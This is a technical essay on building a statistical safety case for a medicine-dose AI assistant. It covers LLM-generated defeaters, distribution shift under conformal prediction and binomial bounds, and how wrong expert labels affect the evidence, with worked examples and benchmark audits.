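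In an early quiz of GPT-4 Turbo, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) asked 22 questions about eliminative argumentation (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*). Two researchers rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The mean rating was 1.40, and the researchers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75. The questions covered the notation and asked for made-up samples, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the model would search a real case for defeaters.

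Shahandashti (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo nine fragments of published cases in a follow-up thesis, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*. When the model had neither an example nor background on the system, its defeaters averaged 4.72 on a scale where lower is better, which the thesis classes as unreasonable. One worked example improved the average to 2.94, or moderately reasonable. The published defeaters were mostly rebutting, so the experiment does not show how well the model finds undercutting ones, which make up most of the dose list. Some of the cases may also have been in the model's training data.

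CoDefeater, a tool from the same year, produced both known and unforeseen defeaters for two systems. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, call this success preliminary. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* lists limited coverage and reliance on human judgement among the weaknesses of such approaches.

The largest of these experiments used GPT-4 on two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Viger (2025) reports in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that three reviewers judged about 52% of 171 generated defeaters to be concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% to be beyond repair, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners added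 about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. The practitioners and the model each found some defeaters that the other had missed, and the practitioners considered the model most useful as a check after their own first pass. These results are encouraging, but they come from the team that developed the method.

Rohlinger and colleagues re-examined the same defeaters, whose number they give as 171 in one place and 172 in another. Their data hold the marks of two reviewers, who scored each part of a defeater 0 (absent or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). To measure agreement they used Cohen's kappa,

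κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Case | What is wrong | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (75 defeaters) | 0.383 | 0.442 | −0.024 |
| CERN (97 defeaters) | 0.167 | 0.329 | 0.147 |

For the "why" part of the cruise-control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%, while chance would give 57%. Kappa is a strict measure here because both reviewers gave most defeaters the top mark, which makes chance agreement high. Even so, a company that kept only the defeaters one reviewer rated highly would have a noticeably different list if it had asked the other.

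Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on the defeaters where the reviewers agreed and tested it on those where they disagreed. They report an average F1 of 0.84, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. But when compared with either reviewer alone, their classifiers scored between 0.32 and 0.76. Their best overall model also gave the top mark for "why" to 40 of the 42 disputed cruise-control defeaters, while the two reviewers gave it to 27 and 22, so it approves too many defeaters to replace a second reviewer.

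Newer models than GPT-4 may well produce fewer useless defeaters, but they will not settle what counts as a good defeater, because the disagreement was between people. The dose company could sensibly ask a model for doubts after the team has written its own list, and have someone check each suggestion against the records.

### Which doubts to examine first

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the top claim stays unsupported until someone has dealt with every defeater. The order of work therefore affects how much time the company wastes, and how soon it learns that the claim will fail. Barrett and colleagues put defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument first, followed by those that would force the widest changes if true. They rank the rest with a score:

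score = (w_P × probability + w_I × impact) / (w_E × effort).

Probability is the chance that the defeater is true, impact is the rise in confidence in the top claim if the defeater proves false, and effort is the work needed to find out. All three run from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight that the team chooses. Their example, from a case about AI and cyberattacks, uses hypothetical numbers and sets all weights to 1. Doubt about whether monitoring would detect a new kind of attack within a day scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. Doubt about whether managers would shut the system down scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate the monitoring first.

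As the paper notes, impact hardly affects the scores in this example because the impact values are about ten times smaller than the probabilities. Adding probability and impact is also questionable. A doubt that is 90% likely to be true but has no impact, and takes the same effort as the monitoring doubt, would score 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 and come first. Multiplying probability by impact avoids this. The monitoring doubt then scores 0.10, the shutdown doubt 0.02 and the doubt with no impact zero.

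The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues had 50 instances of a small language model estimate them over several rounds, with each round after the first given a summary of the previous round's answers. The estimated probabilities of seven of the eight defeaters fell between 62% and 73%, too close together to rank them.

For a statistical bound, the company can calculate how large a fault would push the limit past 1% instead of guessing the fault's impact. For D1, six missed dangerous answers would be enough, which is 0.2% of the answers the experts passed. D3 needs a larger fault. If every question appeared in two wordings and dangerous answers came in pairs, the count would be about 8 in 1,500 and the limit would be 0.96%, which still passes. With three wordings and dangerous answers in threes, the count would be about 5 in 1,000 and the limit would be 1.05%.

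D1 is thus the more delicate of the two, but it should not be examined first. Comparing the questions with each other (D3), looking up who asked them (D8) and checking the version number (D12) need only records and perhaps a day's work. If D8 proves true, the company will have to draw a new sample from patients, and any weeks experts have spent re-marking the old answers will be wasted.

### When to stop searching

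*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* makes the general point that eliminative argumentation does not guarantee that engineers will find every defeater. Even for the binomial step, which has only a few known conditions, nobody can list every way each condition might fail, because the failures depend on what people did with the data. A complete list is even harder to make for the step to real use, because people wrote its premises and, as D11 showed, may have left one out.

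The length of a list of defeaters is a poor measure of how thorough the search was, because teams can pad it with doubts that are easy to dismiss, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating". Teams also don't need to split a doubt further once a single investigation would settle all its variants. Comparing every pair of questions catches most kinds of rewording at once.

A reasonable rule is to stop searching when the team has questioned every premise and every handover of the data, and a new searcher who has not seen the list finds nothing that could push the limit past 1%. The overlap between two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many defeaters both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose the team found ten defeaters, and outsiders who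 had not seen the team's list found nine, six of which were on it. Together they found thirteen. The outsiders found 60% of the team's defeaters, so if they found 60% of all defeaters, there are 15 in total and two are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches were independent and that every defeater was equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

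## Deployment that differs from the calibration data

Two defeaters on the dose assistant's list, D8 (pharmacists asked the marked questions) and D9 (patients' questions change after launch), are examples of distribution shift. In each, the marked cases and the cases in use come from different distributions, so they are not exchangeable. The same mathematics applies to both.

### Four kinds of shift

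In a covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the right answer to any given question stays the same. Suppose patients ask about children twice as often as pharmacists do. The assistant is as reliable on each question as it was in the test, but the 3,000 marked answers give questions about children too little weight.

In a label shift, the proportions of the right answers change, but the questions that go with each answer look the same. During an outbreak of stomach illness, more patients are dehydrated, so "do not take this painkiller" is the right answer more often. If the assistant is worst at recognising those cases, its rate of dangerous answers rises.

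The relation between a question and its right answer can also change. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a syrup between March and June, "two spoonfuls" might go from the right answer to an overdose. The questions look the same, but the experts' marks from March, though correct then, are out of date. People also change their behaviour. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, warn that forecasts of how people will use a new system are often inaccurate, because people use its functions in unforeseen ways.

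Finally, users may ask new kinds of questions, for instance about a medicine that reached the market after the test. None of the 3,000 answers concerns that medicine, so the count of 15 gives no information about how the assistant handles it.

The marked answers are still partly useful in the first two cases, because the assistant's error rate on each type of question, or for each right answer, has not changed. A company that knows the new mix of questions or right answers can recalculate the overall error rate. If the right answers have changed or the questions are of a new kind, recalculating from the old marks will not help.

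### How much a shift can cost

The usual measure of the difference between two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance d, the largest difference between an event's probability under P and under Q. If P and Q differ only in their mix of question types, d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the types' shares. For example, if 5% of the marked questions and 7% of the questions in use concern children, and the rest concern adults, d is 2%.

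In conformal prediction, let P be the source of the calibration questions and Q the source of the questions asked in deployment.

1. Fix the calibration set, which also fixes the threshold.
2. Let A be the event that the right dose for a new question is missing from the returned set. A depends only on the new question and its right answer.
3. By the definition of d, Q(A) ≤ P(A) + d.
4. This is true for every calibration set, so it is also true on average over calibration sets.
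5. The average of P(A) is at most α, the permitted error rate, so coverage in use is at least 1 − α − d.

A 90% target with d = 5% therefore still guarantees 85%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result, which also allows cases to depend on each other. It compares the whole data set with a copy in which the new case has swapped places with an old one. Because a swap changes two positions, the result gives a loss of up to about 2d for independent cases, so the simple derivation is tighter for them.

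The same argument applies to the binomial limit if A is the event that the assistant gives a dangerous answer. With 95% confidence, the rate in use is at most 0.77% + d, so the margin allows a distance of only 0.23%.

That worst case is easy to picture. Suppose a share s of questions in use is of an unseen kind on which the assistant gives a dangerous answer with probability r, and the rest resemble the sample. Taking the limit of 0.77% as the rate on the familiar questions, the overall rate reaches 1% when

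s = (1% − 0.77%) / (r − 0.77%).

| Dangerous answers among the new kind of question | Share of use at which the limit reaches 1% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 2% | 19% |

If the assistant always errs on the new kind of question, the limit passes 1% when about one question in 430 is of that kind. A label shift can do the same without any new kind of question if the cases that draw dangerous answers become about 1.3 times as common, since 1.3 × 0.77% is 1%. Past these points the evidence no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true. If the true rate in the sample's source is only 0.5%, dangerous cases would have to double before the claim became false.

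The distance d is a crude measure because using it means treating every change in the mix of questions as replacing safe answers with dangerous ones. Take the earlier example, in which all 15 dangerous answers came from 150 questions about children. If the share of such questions rises from 5% to 7%, d is 2% and the guaranteed limit is a useless 2.77%. But a tenth of the answers to those questions were dangerous, so the observed rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.7%.

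Barber and colleagues also prove their result for the scores instead of the full cases, which gives a better bound. Patients may word their questions quite differently from pharmacists, which makes the distance between the texts very large. But if the wording hardly affects the assistant, the scores will be close. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. This is enough because a miss always means that the score is above the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound on lost coverage approaches 2, which is uninformative because coverage cannot fall by more than 1, while the new bound still allows intervals with 90% coverage in the limit. The company still has to find out how large the distance is.

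### Measured losses

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested the effect of covariate shift on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times, each time calibrating 90% intervals on one part and testing them on another. Average coverage was 90.2%. They then drew test cases with a bias towards certain values of two of the five input variables. Coverage fell to 82.2%, so errors became nearly twice as common, although the relation between inputs and noise had not changed.

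Larger shifts reduce coverage far more. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated image classifiers on half of the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and kept the same thresholds for altered or newly collected images. The table gives coverage for two of their networks, the older ResNet-50 and the more accurate ViT-B, using a simple threshold method with a 90% target.

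| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Brightness altered | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| Motion blur added | 52.8% | 71.8% |
| Drawings, cartoons and other renderings | 50.4% | 58.1% |
| Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies | 2.9% | 48.6% |

The last row is an extreme case because its images were chosen to make a network fail. Some methods kept their coverage by returning very large sets. On blurred images, one combination of network and method reached 93% coverage, but its sets averaged 253 of the 1,000 possible labels.

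The mildest shift, ImageNet-V2, is the most worrying for the dose claim. It is a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible. Two of the three methods that Kasa and Taylor applied after training covered only 77% to 84% of these images, against a 90% target. In another test with a 99% target, coverage was about 97%, so the error rate roughly tripled from 1% to 3%. The dose claim holds only if the error rate rises by a factor of no more than 1.3. These results don't predict the increase for a dose assistant, because it is a different kind of system and because more accurate networks generally lost less coverage. But they show that even a careful attempt to copy a data source can raise the error rate by much more than the dose claim allows.

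### The dispute over operational profiles

Reliability engineers were arguing about the same problem long before conformal prediction became popular. They test software on demands drawn from an operational profile, which is never exactly right. They disagree about whether test results from a slightly wrong profile still support a slightly weaker claim.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating critical software, firmly rejects the assumption that a small change in the profile will cause only a small change in the software's behaviour. It argues that software has sharp choice points, where its behaviour changes abruptly. This is the chapter's view, not necessarily Littlewood and Rushby's.

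This argument conflates the software's behaviour with its failure rate. If a share p_i of demands belongs to class i, and the software fails on class i with probability q_i, the overall failure rate is the sum of p_i × q_i. Suppose a controller works perfectly below 20 degrees and always fails above it. Moving 0.1% of demands from below 20 degrees to above it raises the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, however abrupt the change in behaviour. A small error in the profile therefore has a small effect on the rate. But the chapter covers claims such as one failure in 100,000 hours, and at that level an effect of 0.1 percentage points would be very large.

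Strigini and Littlewood argue that errors in the operational profile that hardly affect confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would seriously compromise a claim of 1 in a million. Even if engineers could run the very long tests that such a claim needs, they could not be equally confident that the tests represented real use.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out the price of a wrong profile for systems that pass every test. If the system passed n_i tests in class i, and class i makes up a share p_i of real demands, the limit at confidence 1 − α is approximately

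ln(1/α) × the largest value of p_i / n_i.

If each class is as common in use as it was in the tests, every ratio p_i / n_i equals 1/N, where N is the total number of tests. Otherwise, the limit grows by the largest factor by which any class has become more common.

The paper's numerical example has 3,000 failure-free tests divided among five classes. If real demands follow the same profile as the tests, the 95% confidence limit on the failure probability is about 0.1%. One class accounts for only six of the tests, or 0.2%. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, the exact limit is 4.0%, about 40 times as high, while the simple formula gives a factor of 51. With 300 extra tests on that class, the limit rises only to 0.22%, and with 300 extra tests on each of the five classes, it does not rise.

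So a wrong profile can support a weaker claim if somebody knows how wrong it might be, the classes cover everything that happens in use, and the mix of demands within each class stays the same. A class with no tests gets no protection, as with the new medicine. Chen, Mathur and Rego are less reassuring in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*. They simulated programs as random diagrams of steps and found that errors in the reliability estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. However, their four models predict reliability from the failures found during testing, which is a different task from putting an upper limit on the failure rate of a finished system.

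The weakest point of any such calculation is the estimate of how wrong the profile is. Strigini and Littlewood say there is no definitive way to measure this error, even after engineers learn the true profile from experience. They still recommend comparing the test profile with data from operation, because a large difference is at least a warning.

### Weighting the old cases

If the company knows how the mix of questions differs, it can give each calibration case more or less weight. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to do this in conformal prediction under covariate shift. For each question x, they take the likelihood ratio

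w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in the calibration source).

Calibration case i then receives the share

p_i = w(x_i) / [w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)],

where x is the new question. The new question's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an imaginary score of infinity. The threshold is the score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, first reach 90%. If every ratio is 1, all the shares are equal and the result is the ordinary method.

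With the true ratios, the sets again contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. In the wing-noise experiment, weighting raised average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. Coverage varied more from one split to the next than it had without a shift, because the method relied mainly on the few cases with large weights. A common rule of thumb for this loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

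Suppose 300 of the 3,000 marked dose questions came from patients and 2,700 from pharmacists, but patients will ask 90% of the questions in use. Each patient's question then gets a weight of 9 and each pharmacist's question a weight of 1/9. The weights add up to 3,000 and their squares to about 24,333, so n_eff is about 370. In an ordinary sample of 370, the upper limit is 0.81% with no dangerous answers and about 1.3% with one. Even with 3,000 marked answers, a single dangerous one would probably undermine the company's safety claim.

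The method now assumes that the ratios are right. Tibshirani and colleagues note that a large set of unmarked cases from use may be enough to estimate them. That is realistic for five measured variables, but not for every possible wording of a question. The company would have to sort questions into types and assume that, within each type, patients and pharmacists ask the same things. The method also requires that every kind of question in use could have appeared in the calibration source, since otherwise the ratio is infinite. Barber and colleagues point out that the weighted method has no guarantee if there was no shift, so correcting for one can make a valid result invalid.

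Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with a similar method for label shift. Its weights depend on the right answer instead of the question, so the company has to know how often each right answer comes up in use.

Barber and colleagues propose weights that do not depend on the data, such as 0.99 for the most recent case, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on. The loss of coverage is at most a weighted average of the distances between each old case and the new one. On records of electricity use in Australia, coverage of the ordinary method fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. The weighted method needs no knowledge of the shift, but its guarantee is weak if the heavily weighted cases, here the most recent ones, do not resemble the new one.

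Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that a weighted method can work for any joint distribution that has a density. Using it requires knowing the density and, in general, evaluating it for every possible ordering of the data. Eleven cases already have almost 40 million orderings. The method is practical when the system itself causes the shift in a known way, for example when a program picks which experiment to run next and records its probability of picking each one, but a company has no such record for its customers' choices.

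### Allowing for a stated distance

The company can also choose a distance in advance and make the guarantee hold for every distribution within that distance of the calibration distribution. With total variation, this requires only a stricter target. To keep 90% coverage when up to 3% of cases may change in any way, the company calibrates for 93%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold moves from the 901st to the 931st smallest score. If up to 10% of cases may change, the target becomes 100%, and the method has to return every dose on the list.

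Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, distinguish two kinds of change. Every case may change slightly, as when patients misspell the names of medicines, and a small share of cases may change completely, as when some users ask about something else. The method raises the threshold to allow for the slight changes and tightens the target for the complete ones. Unlike some earlier methods of this type, it also covers cases that could not have occurred in the calibration source. They tested it on three image collections, including wildlife photographs with a real shift.

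When the evidence is a count of dangerous answers, there is no threshold to raise. Each safe answer that a misspelling makes dangerous counts in full, and the margin leaves only 0.23% for all effects combined.

The stated distance replaces the assumption of no shift with an assumption of limited shift, which is more honest but still needs support. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two densities, and proposes ways to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabeled deployment cases instead. But unlabeled cases can only show that the questions have changed. If a syrup doubles in strength and patients go on asking the same questions, the correct dose changes but the company's logs will look the same as before.

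### Adjusting after each answer

Online methods correct themselves during use. According to Barber and colleagues, Gibbs and Candès (2021) compare the coverage achieved so far with the target and adjust the method accordingly. A simple rule shows why this works. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. Each time the right dose is missing from the set, raise the threshold by 0.045, and each time it is present, lower the threshold by 0.005. After T questions with M misses, the threshold has changed by

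0.045 M − 0.005 (T − M) = 0.05 M − 0.005 T.

The threshold cannot go much above 1, because every dose is then in the set and the threshold falls. Similarly, it cannot go much below 0. The total change is therefore at most 1.05 in either direction. Over 1,000 questions, there will be between 79 and 121 misses, or roughly 10%, however the questions change.

This guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it is weaker. Prinster and colleagues describe guarantees of this type as most meaningful in the long run, because the method reacts to errors after they have happened. For the dose assistant, each correction would come after a dangerous answer had reached someone. If the threshold is at 0.5 when a sudden change occurs, the method can miss a dozen times in a row before the sets become large enough. The company also has to learn the right dose soon after each question. Such quick feedback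 is plausible for a forecast of electricity use, but not when a patient reads an answer and closes the app.

### Groups that an average hides

A shift can harm individual users even when the overall mix of users stays the same. Strigini and Littlewood warn that a profile built for an "average" user may describe nobody, and that different users of the same program can see quite different reliability. They regard an average profile as useless for a safety system in a plant that needs its own licence. Likewise, a limit of 0.77% for all customers together does not help the hospital in the earlier example, where 2% of answers were dangerous.

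Kasa and Taylor found that high coverage across all images can hide low coverage of many species. They used PlantNet, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. With a 90% target, one combination of network and method covered 89.9% of all images, but its coverage averaged over species was only 50.5%. Across all their networks and methods, between 43% and 74% of species fell below 90%. Many species had only a few test images, so some fell short by chance, but chance doesn't explain the 50.5% average because lucky and unlucky species would roughly cancel out.

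One method that calibrated a separate threshold for each species left only 2% of species undercovered, but its prediction sets contained more than 600 species on average, too many to help anyone identify a plant.

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani studied in 2021 whether any method could do fundamentally better, building on earlier results by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. The ideal is conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for each question and not just on average. Suppose a method achieved this for every possible distribution, and suppose two worlds differ only in the right dose for one question, which is so unusual that it almost certainly isn't among the calibration cases. The calibration data look the same in both worlds, so the method returns the same set. Because its guarantee holds in both worlds, the set must contain each of the two doses at least 90% of the time. The same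 argument works for any dose, so on average the set contains at least 90% of the doses on the list.

They also considered a weaker goal, 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least a given share of the population, without naming the groups in advance. The ordinary method can achieve this with a much stricter target. If the groups may be as small as 5% of cases, a target of 99.5% is enough, because even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, its error rate would be 0.5% / 5% = 10%. They proved that no method that works for all distributions can do substantially better.

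To promise that at most 1% of the dose assistant's answers are dangerous in every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, the same reasoning would require an overall rate of at most 0.05%. A sample of 3,000 answers is too small to show this, even if none of them is dangerous. The company can make promises about groups it names beforehand, such as children, if it marks enough answers for each. In the earlier example, where all 15 dangerous answers concerned children, the upper limit on the rate for children alone is about 15%. Methods that give more weight to calibration cases close to the new question, such as Guan's "localized" method, can help in practice, but the theorem still applies to them.

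### What evidence can settle before launch

To remove D8, the company can run a pilot with patients, mark a random sample of their questions, and calculate a new limit from that sample alone. It then doesn't need weights or a distance, but it does need to show that the pilot's patients resemble later customers. If it can't collect a new sample, it can compare the types of question in the two groups and add tests for the types that patients ask about more often. It can also calculate separate limits for groups such as children.

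D9 is harder, and the company's options differ across the four kinds of shift. Records from an existing telephone advice line would show how much the mix of questions has changed from year to year, which is a reasonable basis for choosing a distance if future years resemble past ones. The company can partly address new kinds of question through design. If the assistant declines to answer about any medicine that was not in the test, a new medicine leads to refusals instead of untested answers, provided the assistant recognises that it was not in the test. The company can test this recognition before launch.

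Evidence from before launch cannot show that the right answers will stay the same or that patients will not use the assistant in unexpected ways. Logs of questions will reveal unexpected uses, but a change in the right answers will show up only when experts mark the assistant's new answers against current guidance. Dangerous answers could go unnoticed until the next marking, so the safety case has to state how long the company may go between markings and why it considers that interval acceptable.

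## Wrong labels and unreliable graders

The 0.77% figure is a limit on the share of answers that these experts would mark as dangerous if they went on marking similar questions, however good or bad their judgement is. The safety case needs a limit on the share of answers that are dangerous, which is the same thing only if the marks are right. D1 on the dose assistant's list, "the experts passed some dangerous answers", is the possibility that some marks are wrong.

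The limit stays within 1% if the experts missed up to five dangerous answers, but six would push it past 1%. Six errors among the 2,985 answers they passed is an error rate of 0.2%, about one in 500.

Published error rates are usually much higher. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) describes a cleaning method that cut the wrong labels in one calibration set from 4.6% to just under 0.9%, still more than four times what the dose claim allows. These figures include errors in every direction, and medical experts may be more careful than the people who label test sets, but the company would need evidence of that.

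### Careless marks and biased marks

The direction of the errors matters more than their number. If the experts reversed 1% of their marks at random, they would wrongly mark about 30 safe answers as dangerous and probably pass no dangerous ones, since nearly all the answers are safe. The count would rise to about 45 and the limit to about 1.9%, so the company would reject an assistant that meets the target.

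*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a method that lets a model answer only when its estimated error rate is low enough. Flipping 10% of the calibration marks at random cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the rate at which the method broke its risk limit from 0.11 to zero. The researchers call this behaviour highly desirable, but it depends on the flips being random.

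Biased marks are more dangerous. Experts who work from an outdated dosing table, or who tend to trust a fluent answer, will mark dangerous answers as safe without marking a similar number of safe answers as dangerous. Collecting more marks does not help, because it only makes the company more confident in a wrong figure. If 1.2% of answers are dangerous and the experts miss half of them, 30,000 marked answers would contain about 180 marked dangerous, which gives an upper limit of 0.68%.

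### Errors in FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro

Expert checking does not guarantee a low error rate. Expert mathematicians write and vet the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath. In May 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, adds that the corrections raised models' scores and left their ranking much the same.

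SWE-bench Pro grades code written by AI models with automatic tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five software engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

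Some of the tests were too strict and rejected working code, while others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. Engineers named insufficient checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so the two reviews of the tests also disagreed. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter flagged, so neither count includes faults the filter missed. The dose company would miss errors in the same way if it re-marked only the answers its experts had hesitated over.

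A grading error can make a safety case too cautious or too optimistic, depending on the claim. If the assistant's experts mark safe answers as unsafe, the dose limit is too high and nobody is harmed. But some safety cases rely on the claim that a model is too weak to do something dangerous, such as writing working attack code. A test that rejects working code makes the model look weaker than it is, so the safety case is too optimistic.

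### Conformal prediction with wrong labels

In conformal prediction, the score of each calibration question depends on which dose the experts marked as right. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* that even when some marks are wrong, the prediction sets usually still contain the right dose as often as promised. A randomly wrong mark tends to fall on a dose to which the model gave a low probability, so the question gets a high score. High scores raise the threshold, which makes the sets larger than necessary.

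They tested this on photographs that had each been labelled by about 50 people, and treated the majority vote as the truth. A single person's labels differed from the majority about 5% of the time. Prediction sets calibrated on one person's labels, with a coverage target of 90%, contained the majority's label about 93% of the time.

The sets contain the marked answer at least 90% of the time. They also contain the right answer at least 90% of the time if right answers score at or below the threshold at least as often as marked answers do. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) credits this condition to earlier work and notes that it has to hold only at the threshold, not at every possible score.

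To see how the condition can fail, suppose that the right answer is "one tablet" for 860 of 1,000 calibration questions and "do not take this medicine" for the other 140. The model cannot tell the two kinds of question apart and always gives "one tablet" a probability of 0.8 and "do not take this medicine" 0.05.

1. With correct marks, 860 questions score 0.2 and 140 score 0.95. The threshold for 90% coverage is the 901st smallest score, 0.95, so every set contains both answers.
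2. Now suppose the experts wrongly mark 50 of the 140 as "one tablet". Then 910 questions score 0.2, and the threshold drops to 0.2.
3. Every set now contains only "one tablet". The sets match the marks 91% of the time but contain the right answer only 86% of the time, and never for the people who should not take the medicine.

Einbinder and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a simulation. When they relabelled 5% of all cases, taken from the rarest classes, as the most common class, coverage fell. They remark that such errors are not uncommon in medicine, where abnormal cases are rare and easily pass for normal ones. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) makes no assumption about how the labels went wrong, and concludes that the errors can push coverage either up or down. The optimistic title of the 2022 paper therefore doesn't settle whether coverage holds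 for the dose assistant, whose worst errors mistake rare cases for common ones.

The stricter target that allows for a limited shift also works for a limited share of wrong marks. If at most 5% could be wrong, the company calibrates for 95% coverage. In the example the threshold becomes the 951st smallest score, which is 0.95, and "do not take" returns to every set. (The 2022 paper prints this adjustment with a plus sign where the argument needs a minus.)

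Other corrections aim to make the sets smaller again. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) reports an experiment with 20% of labels corrupted, in which correction reduced coverage from 93.1% to 90.7% of cases and the average set size from 1.54 labels to 1.47. Such methods need to know how the labels went wrong. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the right threshold from noisy labels if the noise level is known, but assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the right answer, not on the question. That assumption is doubtful for medicine doses, since experts probably err more often on unusual questions.

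Correcting for label noise can be worse than not correcting if the assumed noise level is wrong. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found that assuming too little noise leaves the intervals too wide, while assuming too much makes them too narrow, so they miss the true value too often. In a safety case, shrinking prediction sets by a few hundredths of a label is rarely worth that risk.

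### Measuring how much the experts miss

To deal with D1, the company can give a random sample of the passed answers to a second panel. It should mix in some answers that the first panel called dangerous, without telling the second panel which are which, because people who know that a colleague passed an answer tend to pass it too. The second panel should also work from its own references, because if both panels use the same outdated table, the second will repeat the first's errors.

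Suppose the second panel re-marks a random sample of 1,173 of the 2,985 answers and finds none dangerous. If the first panel had missed six dangerous answers, the sample would include none of them just under 5% of the time. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the first panel missed at most five.

That 5% chance of error adds to the 5% already in the 0.77% limit, so the total could reach 10%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the company can allow 2.5% for each. At 97.5% confidence, 19 dangerous answers give a limit of 0.99% and 20 give 1.03%, so the company can now tolerate only four missed answers. To rule out a fifth missed answer, the panel would have to re-mark 1,557 of the passed answers, more than half, and find none dangerous. If it found even one, the company could not rule out five in total, because with five missed answers a sample of that size would contain at most one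 about 16% of the time, well above the 2.5% allowed.

The random draw is essential. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, separate what the checked marks establish alone from what the sampling design adds. Even with 1,557 clean re-markings, all of the other 1,428 answers could be dangerous, and only random selection makes that practically impossible.

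Choi and her co-authors also show how to use a signal such as the experts' hesitation without biasing the estimate. The company can group the answers by hesitation, sample at random within each group, and weight each group by its size. In their test on a multiple-choice benchmark with 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they drew equal numbers from each group and 2.46 when they drew in proportion to group size.

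Planted cases are a cheaper way to measure the miss rate. The company mixes 100 answers that it knows to be dangerous into the experts' ordinary work and counts how many they pass. Suppose they pass 8. The calculation, again with 2.5% allowed for each part, is as follows:

1. With 15 marked dangerous among 3,000, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous marks is 0.82%.
2. With 8 missed among 100 planted cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is 15.2%.
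3. The experts therefore catch at least 84.8% of dangerous answers, and the corrected limit is 0.82% / 0.848 ≈ 0.97%.

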